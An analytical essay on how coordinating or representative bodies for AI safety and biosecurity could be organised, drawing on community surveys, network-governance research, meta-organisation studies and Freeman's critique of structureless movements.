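# Coordinating and representative bodies for AI safety and biosecurity: how they could be designed and what they have achieved

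## What would a coordinating body do, and who has asked for one?

A coordinating body is an organisation or standing forum whose main job is to help other organisations fit their work together. Aid agencies, hospitals and scientific disciplines have long had them. People working on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence or biology have only a few small ones, and some of them have been asking for more since at least 2023.

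The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and organisers who work mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In 2025 it had roughly 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. A little over half worked in technical research and the rest in policy, governance and advocacy. They worked at around a hundred organisations, about half of which had five or fewer full-time people. Many of these organisations are university research groups, non-profit institutes, think tanks or campaigns, but the count also includes safety teams inside companies such as Google DeepMind and government offices such as the UK AI Security Institute. These figures are rough estimates because they cover only organisations with a visible AI safety label. They leave out academics who do the same work under another name, and they probably miss much of the work in China.

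Biosecurity is work to prevent the deliberate or careless release of dangerous biological agents, and here it includes preparation for engineered pandemics. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a recruiting essay, gives an estimate of about 160 people who work full-time on biological risks grave enough to threaten humanity's future. They are a small part of a much larger field. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites about $130 billion of worldwide spending on disease outbreaks, little of it directed at the worst cases. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, a newsletter by Tessa and Anemone (2025), carried news from 16 varied bodies, including CEPI (a global partnership for vaccine development), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, university centres, small non-profits and two grant-makers. Biosecurity specialists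 can often work through existing health and security institutions, whereas AI safety had to build most of its own.

Both communities drew much of their early money and staff from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The tie is closest for AI safety. Global health and animal welfare already had followings when EA took them up, but AI safety "grew up inside EA", as a commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* put it. The movement's central organisation is the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and an online forum, supports hundreds of local groups, handles communications and makes grants, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. People who want a coordinating body for AI safety tend to point to CEA as the model.

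### Coordinating, representing and communicating

Suppose a government is preparing an AI bill, as the British government seemed to be in mid-2025, and twenty groups want to influence it. A coordinating body would help the groups learn what the others plan to ask for, so that each could adjust its own plans before going to the minister separately. A representative body would go to the minister itself, claiming a mandate to speak or negotiate for its members, as a doctors' association does when it bargains with a health ministry over pay. A communications service would give every group the same polling, tested wording and press contacts, and let each decide what to ask for.

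Anyone who claims to speak for a field has to show that the field agreed, whereas coordination can be very light. *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (2025), a newsletter from the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), invited organisers of AI safety groups to a monthly 25-minute call. Such a call can do some good even if half the invitees stay away.

### What such a body could do

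Most of the proposed functions are what economists call public goods. They benefit many organisations, including those that contribute nothing, so no single organisation has reason to bear the cost. The organisers of the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run EA's community-building work, used that term when they asked invitees what would help many people but was in nobody's direct interest to do.

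Directories and maps are the most common answer, and several exist. *Map of AI Safety v2* announces the second edition of an online map that sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories, including advocacy, forecasting and funding. Biosecurity World is a similar map for biosecurity. Academic researchers review each submission and keep a public record of whom they included and why, so that anyone can challenge their decisions. These directories are most useful to newcomers and funders. Established organisations gain least because they already know one another, but a directory is worth little without them. This imbalance helps to explain why the EA Hub, an attempt to list every member of the EA community, failed, as joining took individuals too much effort. One proposed remedy is to list, by location, only a couple of hundred well-informed people, few enough for a handful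 of volunteers to keep track of.

Directories also go out of date, and the people they would help may not know they exist. In January 2023 a public list of funders still included the FTX Future Fund, two months after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it had collapsed. An independent researcher in London who wanted colleagues to work beside had never come across the directory of AI safety communities that would have pointed to some. A directory also doesn't show how the work of those it lists fits together. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* gives an overview of this. Its author knew of no other single overview, drew this one after six to twelve months of getting to know the field, and asked for corrections.

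A list of who owns which project would come closer to preventing duplicated work. One invitee to the 2023 forum asked for a shared spreadsheet that names the person directly responsible for each important project. It would help anyone about to start a similar project, and funders with two near-identical applications. But the work of filling it in falls on people who may be telling competitors for the same grants what they plan to do next. The list can also do harm, because a name beside a project may keep others away long after the named person has lost interest. A commenter with experience of cataloguing such work thought one person could cover 80% of EA projects within a week. That seems plausible for compiling the list, but it doesn't account for keeping it up to date. Tessa and Anemone's newsletter is a looser version, in which organisations report what they have been doing.

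It is clearer who would use shared legal and payroll services. A group of three people who want to hire a fourth in a country where they have no legal entity must either set one up or find somebody to act as the formal employer. Setting one up costs much the same for a staff of four as for a staff of forty, so small groups gain most from sharing. A larger organisation that already has these arrangements has little reason to take on other groups' liabilities. The same applies to other administration. AI Safety Collab handles applications, scheduling and facilitator training for local groups that run an introductory course, so local organisers can focus on finding participants and leading discussions. It reports a 54% completion rate and average satisfaction of 9.5 out of 10, but these figures don't measure how much work the shared administration saves. PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for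 a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, divides work in a similar way. Its global body provides sign-up systems, volunteer onboarding and small grants, while national groups lobby and talk to the press.

The weakness of central services is that local groups depend on them and may lose them if the provider runs out of money. A group that keeps its own books, even badly, avoids that risk. When PauseAI disclosed that it had money only until October, a commenter asked whether organisers of local chapters knew that the central systems they relied on might be gone within six months.

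Crisis response is harder to fund, because the capacity goes unused until something goes wrong. EA lost a major donor when FTX collapsed, and the reputation of everyone who had accepted the money suffered. When the 2023 forum's organisers asked what EA and related communities should learn from this, six respondents wanted crisis teams, rehearsed scenarios, prepared communications and leaders with the authority to coordinate a response. Seven wanted better governance, a category that included more decentralised systems, so that the community would rely less on a few organisations and people. Nobody seems to have worked out how to have both, since a crisis team needs authority to do more than pass on messages, and that authority would make it another central point that can fail.

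Common standards can apply to competitors as well as colleagues. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check orders and customers for signs of danger (gene synthesis screening). A company that does this alone pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers to a competitor that does not, while everyone gets the safety benefit. A common standard removes this disadvantage if competitors adopt it too, but those who stay out can undo much of the good. Standards can also be prohibitions. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* describes a scientific consensus against ever building mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life, which would probably evade many immune defences. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and others help coordinate the international discussion. Only about ten people work on the problem full-time, and the essay points out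 that norms get broken, as they were by He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

### What BlueDot heard in Britain

Pooled research and joint policy requests are the functions with something like field evidence behind them. In 2025 BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, spoke to about 30 people at think tanks, policy research groups and grassroots campaigns, mostly in the UK. It found that they coordinated through group chats, monthly meetings and occasional conversations. Most did not know what other organisations were doing, though they wanted to share lessons and work together. BlueDot's writer knew of no explicit effort to coordinate them, but invited correction.

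Polling is the clearest example of waste in BlueDot's account, though BlueDot describes it as something that might happen and names no poll. It is therefore better read as an illustration suggested by the interviews than as a documented loss. An organisation may pay for an expensive survey of public attitudes to AI risk while others run campaigns without knowing that the findings exist. The usual public-goods explanation does not quite fit, because somebody has already paid for the survey. The findings only need to be distributed, which the organisation could do by email if it had a reason to and knew whom to send them to. A body that commissioned polls jointly would also split the bill, but negotiating the questions would take a long time.

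According to BlueDot's account of policy requests, organisations sometimes unintentionally undermined one another by framing the issue inconsistently or asking for incompatible things. One interviewee said this gave the government the impression that civil society groups could not agree on what they wanted, which made it easier to do nothing. If so, every group would gain from a joint request, but each would have to give up some of its own agenda to get one. The interviewee's claim is one person's view of how officials think, and BlueDot does not report asking any officials.

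Better communication would not have been enough either, because BlueDot's interviewees disagreed sharply about whether a British AI bill was worth pursuing. Some thought that the European Union's code of practice would be sufficient, or that forcing a bill through could waste political capital on weak rules and endanger the AI Security Institute's privileged access to companies' models. Others saw a rare opportunity, because the government took catastrophic risk seriously and Britain's example might influence other countries. Most agreed only that more public concern about AI risk would help, even without a specific request attached. A joint statement saying so would have been easy to sign, but it would have given a minister little help in deciding what to put in the bill.

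The interviews are also limited because BlueDot doesn't say how many people reported each problem or estimate how much time or money was lost. The most widespread complaint was instead that too few people did public-facing advocacy, and almost every organisation wanted more of it. With so few people in the field, two groups may duplicate some work while most of what is needed goes undone, and a coordinator would do more good by pointing out those gaps than by reducing the duplication.

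### The calls for a body

In early 2023 Severin Seehrich, who had just organised a two-week retreat on AI safety, published a list of projects the field could use. One was an umbrella non-profit, for any country without one, that would help people enter the field and serve as a central exchange. Seehrich wanted as little administration as possible and advised founders to check first whether someone already offered the services they planned. Seehrich also described a cheap minimum version, a single coordinator with no decision-making power who would keep track of what everyone was doing, publish it, and tell people whom to work with. Seehrich thought this role would work only if both established organisations and newcomers recognised the coordinator. In the discussion that followed, a member of CEA's events team said he was lightly exploring support for a global AI safety conference, which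 would probably not carry CEA's or EA's name.

A similar wish came from nearer the centre of the movement that autumn, when invitees to the Meta Coordination Forum listed projects they would like to see. These included cause-specific community-building organisations, analogous to what CEA does for EA. This is weak support, because the organisers described the list as a brainstorm, the respondents wrote quickly, and nobody rated anyone else's suggestions. One respondent, asked what they did not want to see, named community-building projects that split off either near-term or long-term causes from EA as a whole.

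CEA was meanwhile doing some of the work itself, matching organisers of AI safety student groups with experienced mentors and bringing them together at events. But it had doubts about being the right organisation for this. When it advertised for a co-founder to turn the work into a separate organisation, it said that the groups could benefit from more ambitious and specialised support, and that not everything it had learned from EA groups applied to AI safety groups.

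Marius Wenk made the fullest argument in *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* (2025), which asked for a CEA for AI safety, or an equivalent of the Good Food Institute, which supports work on alternative proteins. Wenk argued that outside London and Berkeley, people in the field were scattered and those far from a hub had trouble finding a way in. The post builds on Seehrich's list and gives three reasons why CEA works: it can fund new groups where they would do the most good, it knows how to support small groups, and people looking for help know that it exists. The grants need not be large. The Good Food Institute gives each of its student groups about $1,000 a year in basic funding.

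Funding is the important part of that argument because it separates the body Wenk wants from what already existed. Wenk praised ENAIS, which was trying to connect the same people, but thought it had too little funding to become the body he had in mind. The Center for Existential Safety's *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call* offers leaders of organisations a monthly meeting on strategy, and 23 people had signed up for one of these meetings. A commenter on Wenk's post called Kairos the closest thing to a CEA for AI safety, but added that it had chosen to concentrate on student groups.

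Wenk's post also contains a reason for patience. CEA dates from 2011 and the Good Food Institute from 2016, while most of the major AI safety organisations appeared around 2020 or later, so these fields may differ in how well connected they are largely because of their age. Wenk expects strong national organisations to coordinate by default, since the people who run them already meet at conferences. On that view, the international body is useful mainly in countries that have no national organisation yet.

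All of these calls come from people who organise the field. Organisers are well placed to notice when several groups raise the same question, but they are also the people a new body would employ. In 2023, CEA staff asked AI safety experts what infrastructure the field needed. The suggestions they reported included a journal or a better research forum, conferences, courses, office spaces, a media push and outreach to senior professionals, but not a general coordinating body.

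### Should AI safety separate from effective altruism?

A CEA for AI safety makes most sense if AI safety is a field of its own, since the existing CEA can serve it if it is a branch of EA. The 2023 forum's organisers asked two groups about this. The first was the forum's 45 invitees, 41 of whom answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
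| Most EA outreach should discuss AI safety as a cause | 5.6 |
| Most AI safety outreach should avoid presenting EA ideas or assuming EA frameworks | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety student groups | 5.4 |
| Some EA principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |

These people wanted AI safety to keep getting recruits from EA but to stop looking like EA. They were much less sure whether the field should keep EA's habits of thought.

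The survey of experts was smaller, and Justen, Base and Li, all on CEA's staff, reported that 19 of the 54 AI safety experts the organisers approached had replied. A majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations that wanted to contribute to AI safety should drop the brand, and a majority favoured separate student groups at the top 20 universities. Respondents were uncertain about extending that to the top 100, or about opening separate offices in cities where EA already had them. Most also thought that contact with EA generally improved people's work on AI safety, through better reasoning and more sensible priorities, though some mentioned bad associations and promising researchers drawn into abstract or unproductive problems. Justen and colleagues warn that the respondents were experts whom experienced CEA employees knew well, and that CEA is less likely to know experts who think EA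 makes the work worse. This is a reason to discount the respondents' favourable view of EA, but less of a reason to discount their advice to drop the brand, since they were on good terms with CEA.

The invitees leaned towards agreeing that there was a leadership vacuum that someone needed to fill, with a mean of 4.8. This result is easy to misuse because the statement was about the EA community, not AI safety, and combined two claims. At least one respondent thought that the vacuum existed but should stay unfilled, and that leaders should be more open about how decentralised EA is.

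These answers date from 2023, when the field was perhaps half its 2025 size, and later surveys have only partly followed them up. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* repeated the questions with 25 attendees of the next year's forum. Agreement remained strong on separate student groups and on bringing in people from outside EA. The one significant change was lower support for promoting AI safety above other EA ideas, though Rethink Priorities cautions that this may reflect different attendees. Aldred's *Community Polls for the Community* (May 2025) opened several of the questions to anyone on the EA Forum. One participant agreed in principle that AI safety outreach should leave EA out, but worried that the field would then focus on survival and neglect welfare, including that of digital minds.

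By October 2025, EA was instead asking what to do about the rise of AI safety. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that some people saw EA as a legacy movement that would fade away. He wanted it to take on neglected problems of the transition to advanced AI that fall outside AI safety in the usual sense, such as the welfare and character of AI systems. For the latest survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026), 59 attendees of a summit run by CEA answered questions about risk, timelines and priorities. They broadly agreed that talent was the field's binding constraint. A commenter objected that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject and that the event's reading list had steered them. An organiser accepted that there was some such effect but thought it was smaller than the commenter claimed.

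### When overlap is useful

A coordinating body that tried to remove all overlap would do damage, because some overlap is useful. Duplication is wasteful when the people repeating the work would have dropped or changed it had they known of each other. A laboratory may deliberately repeat another's experiment to check the result, and two teams may pursue rival methods for making an AI system safe because nobody can tell which will work. A second poll on attitudes to AI can be worth the money if it shows that the answer stays the same when the wording changes. It is wasteful if the second group would have been content with the first group's numbers but had never heard of them.

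By this test, information is the safest thing for a coordinator to provide, because people who learn of similar work can still carry on if they think they have a better approach. Rankings are more contentious, and two community builders argued about them on the EA Forum. One said she would be very worried by a consensus on which AI safety projects deserved priority, since it would more likely be groupthink than wisdom. She wanted organisers to know each other and each other's projects, and to form their own opinions. The other replied that newcomers cannot evaluate everything themselves, that donors and job-seekers already rely on published recommendations and benefit from them, and that a published rating is easier to challenge than an impression spread across many forum threads. The reply is fair for newcomers but weaker for funders, because if a mistaken ranking steers most of the money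 in a small field, few people will be working on the alternatives that could reveal the mistake.

How much this matters depends on how far people agree about what works. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* claims a strong consensus on how to reduce the worst biological risks: protective equipment, defences for buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. That is an advocate's summary, but if it is roughly right, the main task is to divide up an agreed list, and two groups working on the same item should at least talk. AI safety has no such list. In the 2026 survey, respondents on average leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, but those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

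## How could such a body be organised?

How much agreement a coordinating body needs depends on its task and on who runs it. For decades, public administration researchers have studied the question of who runs such bodies, mostly among hospitals, charities and public agencies that must work together but cannot give each other orders.

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) describes three forms of governance for networks. It defines a network as three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a shared goal as well as their own goals.

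Under shared governance, the members run the network themselves, on roughly equal terms and without a separate office. A lead organisation is a member that makes the main decisions and handles the network's administration while still doing its own work. In community health this is often a hospital, because patients and money already pass through it. The lead organisation may pay the costs alone, collect contributions from the other members or control access to outside grants. A network administrative organisation (NAO) is a separate body that exists only to run the network. It can be a single person or have a director, staff and a board of members' representatives.

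Ten AI safety groups that take turns hosting a monthly call have shared governance. If one group's staff always run the call, keep the mailing list and apply for joint grants, that group has become the lead organisation. If the ten groups jointly hire someone independent of them all to do this work, they have a network administrative organisation (NAO).

### Four conditions

Provan and Kenis argue that no form is best everywhere. Which one works depends, in their view, on four conditions.

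| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for network-level skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| NAO | Moderately widespread | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

How widely trust extends among members matters more than how deep it is. Shared governance works only if most members trust most of the others. A lead organisation can work with less widespread trust, because each member deals mainly with the lead. A network administrative organisation (NAO) falls in between, because the members have to supervise its staff together.

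The number of members matters because the number of possible relationships between them grows much faster. Six organisations form 15 pairs, twelve form 66 and a hundred form 4,950. Provan and Kenis think shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, a figure based on research into small groups. In larger networks, they expect members either to ignore common problems or to spend a great deal of time on them.

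The third condition is agreement on what the network is for. Members don't have to be similar, and similarity can hurt, because similar organisations may compete for the same clients or money and so have reason to withhold information. If agreement is moderately low, a lead organisation can make decisions that the members could not reach themselves, though Provan and Kenis doubt that this arrangement lasts. If agreement is extremely low, they see little point in having a network.

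Network-level skills are those that the joint work requires but individual members may lack, such as writing grant applications, checking quality, settling disputes or lobbying. A network needs them more when its members depend heavily on one another's work, or when a funder or regulator makes demands on the whole network. An NAO can hire people for these jobs, whereas a lead organisation may lack the right skills and be reluctant to pay for them.

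The scheme is plausible, but researchers have barely tested it. *Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 empirical studies that cited the original article and found that only six considered all four conditions. It called the evidence on what explains the choice of form "small and primarily anecdotal", and concluded that all eight of the 2008 propositions had yet to be verified. Most of the studies were case studies, and the most common sector was health and social work. Among studies of a single form, 50 looked at NAOs, 35 at lead organisations and only 12 at shared governance, which is how a small AI safety network would probably start. The table is therefore better used as a checklist of likely problems than as a formula.

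### Three tensions

Provan and Kenis describe three tensions that managers face in any network, even one with a suitable form. They acknowledge that nobody had studied how these tensions differ between forms.

Efficiency conflicts with inclusion, because involving people in a decision makes them more committed to it but takes time. In networks with shared governance, enthusiasm often fades and a few members do most of the work, which frustrates them. A lead organisation is quicker, but the other members may lose interest if it puts its own needs first. A network administrative organisation (NAO) can take over routine work and leave strategy to the members, though they may find the NAO bureaucratic.

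A network also needs two kinds of legitimacy. Internally, members must believe that working with possible competitors is worth their time. Externally, funders and officials must see the network as more than an occasional meeting. These needs conflict when the network's director meets a minister without the members, who also need to impress their own donors. Shared governance favours internal legitimacy, while a lead organisation favours external legitimacy because it can use its existing reputation. A network administrative organisation (NAO) has to attend to both but tends to do so one at a time. Human and Provan, who studied two networks of wood-processing firms, found that attention shifted only after neglect of one side had caused a crisis.

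Finally, networks need to be flexible enough to change and stable enough for members to learn whom they can rely on. Shared governance adapts most easily as members come and go, while the other two forms are more stable. In a 1995 study of community mental health systems, Provan and Milward found that stability was a major factor in how well networks served clients, even where money was short. Balancing the two is hard in a field growing as fast as AI safety, because a fixed structure would soon leave out many of the newcomers, yet people need to know in advance whom to call in a crisis.

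### When the members are organisations

In a separate line of research, Ahrne and Brunsson (2005) pointed out in *Organizations and meta-organizations* that most theories of organisation assume members are individual people, although many bodies have other organisations as members. They called these bodies meta-organisations and argued that they work differently from organisations of individuals.

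An association of research institutes may compete with its own members for grants, staff and press attention. Each institute also needs to make its own decisions for outsiders to take it seriously. *Exploring meta organizations' diversity and agency* (Garaudel, 2020) describes this as competition over identity, autonomy and authority, and notes that such bodies rely more on consensus than on hierarchy.

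*Meta-Organizations* (Berkowitz, Brunsson and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why disputes in such bodies are hard to settle. A representative who is persuaded by the others must still persuade colleagues in their own organisation. One member, one vote looks less fair when members differ greatly in size. Expelling a difficult member can make the body less relevant, because it then covers less of the field. Members also usually have far more money than the body they belong to, which makes it cheap to found but dependent on its richest members. Many such bodies are therefore weak or slow, and most of the rules they make are voluntary standards.

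Roux and Lecocq's study of business cooperatives, summarised by Berkowitz and colleagues, found that the cooperatives achieved more of what their members wanted as the secretariat (the office that does the daily work) gained powers. But the members also increasingly regretted losing control.

AI safety organisations are unusually small, so a secretariat of six would have more staff than many of its members. Small groups might then have to compete with it for grants, while the few large institutes and company teams could still ignore it.

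### Six choices and four designs

A body's founders must decide who may join. Admitting only organisations would exclude independent researchers, and admitting AI companies' safety teams would put them in the same body as campaigners who want those companies to stop. Some meta-organisations bring together members with opposed interests, but those members are likely to agree on less.

The mandate should state what staff may do without the members' approval. For example, staff might be free to publish a directory but need approval before signing a public statement.

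The voting rule can decide who controls the body. In an association of fifty groups with four staff each and ten institutes with forty each, one vote per organisation would give the small groups 50 of the 60 votes. Votes in proportion to staff would give the institutes two-thirds. Requiring consensus avoids having to choose between these rules but gives every member a veto.

Funding the body raises the same problem. If those sixty members split the cost of a $240,000 office equally, each would owe $4,000 a year, which is a minor expense for an institute but a serious one for a volunteer group. Fees that rise with a member's size are easier on small groups but give the largest payers more influence. A grant removes the need for fees but gives staff more reason to please the funder than the members.

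Sanctions matter most where one member can gain by breaking a common rule. A body that runs a directory can correct or remove an entry, but one that sets safety standards needs a way to deal with a company that falsely claims to follow them. Expulsion is the obvious penalty, though the company may continue as before without being a member.

Founders also need to decide when the body should close, which is easiest at the start. Provan and Kenis expect an NAO, the most formal structure they describe, to be the hardest to change. A fixed end date that members can extend requires those who want the body to continue to justify it.

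The table compares four possible designs on these choices.

| Choice | Small information secretariat | Membership association with elected board | Convening by a funder | Specialised service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone in the field; no formal membership | Organisations that meet entry rules | People the funder invites | Clients who need the service |
| Mandate | Collect and share information | Whatever the members' rules allow | Help participants compare plans | One defined task, such as payroll or screening tools |
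| Who decides | Staff | Board, with members voting on major questions | Funder sets the agenda; participants make their own plans | Managers, within contracts |
| Who pays | Grant | Members' fees, perhaps with grants | Funder | Clients' fees or a grant |
| Sanctions | Correct or remove an entry | Warning, suspension, expulsion | No further invitation; fear of losing grants | End the contract |
| When it closes | When people stop using or updating it | On a set date or by members' vote | When the funder loses interest | When the task ends or clients leave |

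Convening by a funder is the quickest of the four to start, because people who would ignore a newcomer's invitation will accept a funder's. An anonymous survey of invitees to the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum gives some evidence of this influence. It asked how much their organisations ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, when setting priorities, on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The mean was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for CEA, whose events team ran the forum. Only 23 of the 45 people approached answered, and most of the invitees worked on EA's community-building, so the figures may not hold for AI safety groups. The survey also didn't distinguish deference to Open Philanthropy's money from deference to its judgement. Still, the gap suggests that organisations defer much less to a body that runs meetings than to one that funds the people who attend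 them.

That influence makes frank discussion harder. A group that depends on a funder has little reason to tell a room that includes that funder that its project duplicates another group's. In the main survey before the same forum, three respondents listed relying on Open Philanthropy, or doing too little to find other funders, among the mistakes they feared the community was making.

An information secretariat needs little agreement and threatens nobody's independence, but it cannot make anyone act on what it publishes. A specialised service is the easiest to judge, because clients who pay for it can leave if it is no good, though this test is weaker if a grant makes the service free. An association can do the most, because its members can authorise it to set rules or negotiate, but deciding how it should use those powers also gives them the most to argue about.

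The designs can also be combined. Van den Oord and colleagues, citing an earlier study, report that in the Universal Postal Union, which organises mail between countries, a congress of members sets policy and a separate administrative body carries it out. A field-wide association could similarly contract out its directory or payroll while its members decide on its public statements.

### A whole field and a dozen companies

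The four conditions favour different forms of organisation when applied to AI safety as a whole. A public map of the field listed 247 actors at the end of 2024, including funders and training programmes as well as research groups. There are more than 30,000 possible pairs among them, which rules out shared governance. The number of actors therefore favours an NAO, as does the need for lobbying or fundraising skills if the body is to do that work.

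Agreement on goals is much lower than an NAO is supposed to need. Even BlueDot's interviewees, most of them in one country, were split over a single bill. Nobody seems to have measured trust, but it is probably strong within the Berkeley and London hubs and weak overall. Low agreement and uneven trust both favour a lead organisation. But the members would all have to trust the same organisation, and the survey figures suggest that a funder would have a better chance than CEA of filling that role. If agreement is low enough, the field should have no common network.

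Provan and Kenis don't say which condition should take priority in such a case. They predict that a form will do worse the more conditions it fails to fit and the larger each mismatch, but they don't weight the conditions or say where "moderate" ends and "many" begins.

One solution is to choose a smaller task. Members only need to agree on the network's own goals, and organisations that disagree about halting AI development may all want an accurate directory. A small secretariat, which would be an NAO with a narrow job, could run the directory. Groups that need closer cooperation, such as seven organisations working on the same bill, could govern themselves and tell the secretariat what they are doing. The drawback is that nobody could commit the whole field to anything.

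Suppose a dozen DNA synthesis companies want a common screening standard. There are too many of them for shared governance to be comfortable, but few enough for all their representatives to meet together. They agree fairly closely on this one task. The work also takes specialised skill, because somebody has to keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date, test the screening software and deal with governments. Three of the conditions therefore fit an NAO reasonably well.

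Trust is the condition in doubt. A company that turns away a suspicious customer can't tell whether a competitor has accepted the order. Independent audits would help, but the companies would have to trust the auditor with commercial secrets before it had a track record. Provan and Kenis treat trust as a condition for choosing a form, but they also describe building trust as part of a network facilitator's job. Their account therefore leaves it unclear whether these companies should wait until they trust one another before founding the body, or found it to build that trust.

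The largest company could run the scheme instead, as a lead organisation. It would already have the staff and software, but its rivals might have to show it their orders. Giving it this role could also harm competition. Megali, whose study Berkowitz and colleagues also summarise, examined an online advertising industry body that created common standards in response to ad-blocking and left some of the enforcement to its members. Google's presence helped to get the rules enforced, but the arrangement also strengthened Google's market position and raised antitrust concerns.

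### Growing from local groups upwards

In the designs so far, somebody founds the body directly. Marius Wenk, who called for a CEA for AI safety, would rather build one up in Europe, starting with local groups, then national organisations, then an international network.

Starting a group in one city is an inexpensive way to test demand. If nobody comes, a national organisation on the same model will probably struggle too, unless interest is spread thinly across the country. Groups that succeed can expand or join with others to form a national organisation. Wenk considers this the key level because a national organisation can run courses in the local language, knows the country's politics and gives outsiders a single point of contact. The international network would then grow out of the strongest national organisations. Wenk suggested it might start under the name of one of them and use that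 organisation's reputation when applying for grants.

Wenk's own examples only partly support this sequence. Effective Altruism Switzerland grew out of a group in Geneva, but it is not an AI safety organisation. AI Safety Bulgaria began in 2024 with a few volunteers running courses for the whole country, and only later built up a network in Sofia. In France, students from four universities worked nationally from the start, and their organisation later produced CeSIA, a national AI safety centre. The British government created what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million. Starting locally is one route among several, and its main attraction is that little is lost if it fails.

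A commenter objected that the borrowed name might mislead people and win less support for an international network, and asked how a national organisation could expand abroad without sacrificing its original work. Wenk accepted that the name could reduce support but thought it very hard to start an international network from nothing. Wenk described smaller steps, in which a national organisation would hold monthly calls with its neighbours, publicise the calls and make it easy for others to join. Each participant would give a little staff time at first, and the network would later get a coordinator, a website and its own name.

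This would take the network from shared governance, or light leadership by one member, to something like an NAO. Provan and Kenis expect surviving networks to move in this direction and seldom back. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions began informally, then had a lead organisation and finally an NAO, according to one of the studies that van den Oord and colleagues reviewed. But the reviewers found few studies of such changes, and not all of them fit this pattern. One network moved from a lead organisation towards shared leadership while its members were repairing trust, and a regional effort to prepare for rising seas became less centralised.

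The commenter's second question raises the harder problem of how a lead organisation becomes an independent body. Somebody has to decide to hand over control, and the national organisation that has supplied the staff and the name may by then prefer to keep control. Partners could reduce that risk by agreeing on the terms of the handover before they apply for their first joint grant.

Growth from below is also slowest in countries with no existing group, where help is scarcest. An international body could found groups there, as some meta-organisations do when they lack suitable national members. But groups founded and funded by the international body would be poorly placed to hold it to account.

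## Could any body represent AI safety or biosecurity?

A representative body needs members who can give it a mandate and withdraw it. AI safety has many supporters but no members in this sense. Frazier (2024) observed in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that people belong to the community because they share certain worries, without having to join anything. He compared it to play-doh, which is shaped by whoever held it last. Journalists and officials still want to know what the community thinks, so in practice they ask whoever is well known.

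### The case for formal leaders

In 2026 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field, argued that AI safety badly needs formal leaders, and that EA as a whole may need them too. The writer claimed that every community has leaders, whether or not it appoints them, because people want someone to coordinate their work, set a direction, give advice and take final responsibility. If nobody holds an office with those duties, in the writer's view, people look to whoever has money, prestige or good contacts.

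The writer named three informal leaders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provides more than half of the community's funding. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, influences which research becomes popular and how soon people expect very powerful AI. Even turning down a job there earns respect. Constellation is a research centre that began as a group of friends sharing an office. Its circle includes people from Coefficient Giving, Anthropic and two research organisations, Redwood Research and METR. The writer had spent time inside and outside this circle, and thought people gained influence there just by talking to the right colleagues at lunch.

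None of the three asked to lead, and the writer credits them all with good work but objects that they answer to nobody in the movement. The community didn't give them their influence, so it can't take it away. It also has no official spokespeople, so the press and the public choose them, including some who never wanted the job. The writer imagines that Anthropic employees resent having to answer for campaigners who want much stricter regulation, and that the funder's leaders resent being associated with the EA brand. The writer considered the problem somewhat urgent because a stock market listing of Anthropic would probably bring in far more money and further strengthen the informal leaders.

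The evidence is best for the funder. In the 2023 survey, EA organisers reported deferring to it far more than to CEA. *Deconfusion Part 3*, an essay on EA's social structure, similarly describes causes competing for money through "somewhat opaque" decisions by funders and community leaders. The account of Constellation rests on one person's experience, and the claims about resentment are guesses.

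### Freeman's remedies

The argument closely follows Freeman's about the women's liberation movement in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972). Many of the movement's groups refused on principle to have leaders or rules, but Freeman argued that this removed only formal structure. Friends who talked outside meetings still settled matters among themselves, and the other members could not challenge rules they didn't know about. She saw these elites as friends who happened to take part in the same politics, not as conspirators.

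Freeman knew of only three ways to find out what a large group thinks: a vote, an opinion survey, or a meeting that selects spokespeople. The women's liberation movement used none of them to communicate with the public, so reporters turned to women who were already in the public eye. Other members resented these "stars" but could not remove them, because the movement had never appointed them. Some stars left after other members attacked them, and others stopped feeling responsible to the movement. Media training would not have solved this, since it makes a spokesperson more persuasive without giving her a mandate.

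Freeman proposed seven principles. The last column applies them to AI safety.

| Principle | Freeman's reason | What AI safety would need |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate specific tasks to specific people by democratic means | People who accept a task are more likely to do it | An electorate |
| Make those people answer to whoever chose them | The group keeps the final say | A way to dismiss a spokesperson |
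| Spread authority widely | Nobody monopolises power, and office-holders must consult | Several office-holders instead of one president |
| Rotate tasks, but not too quickly | People come to treat a job they hold for long as their property | Fixed terms, long enough to learn the job |
| Assign tasks by ability, interest and responsibility | Being liked is a poor qualification | Open applications, and training for newcomers |
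| Share information often and with everyone | Those who hear news first form an opinion without the rest | Published notes of private meetings |
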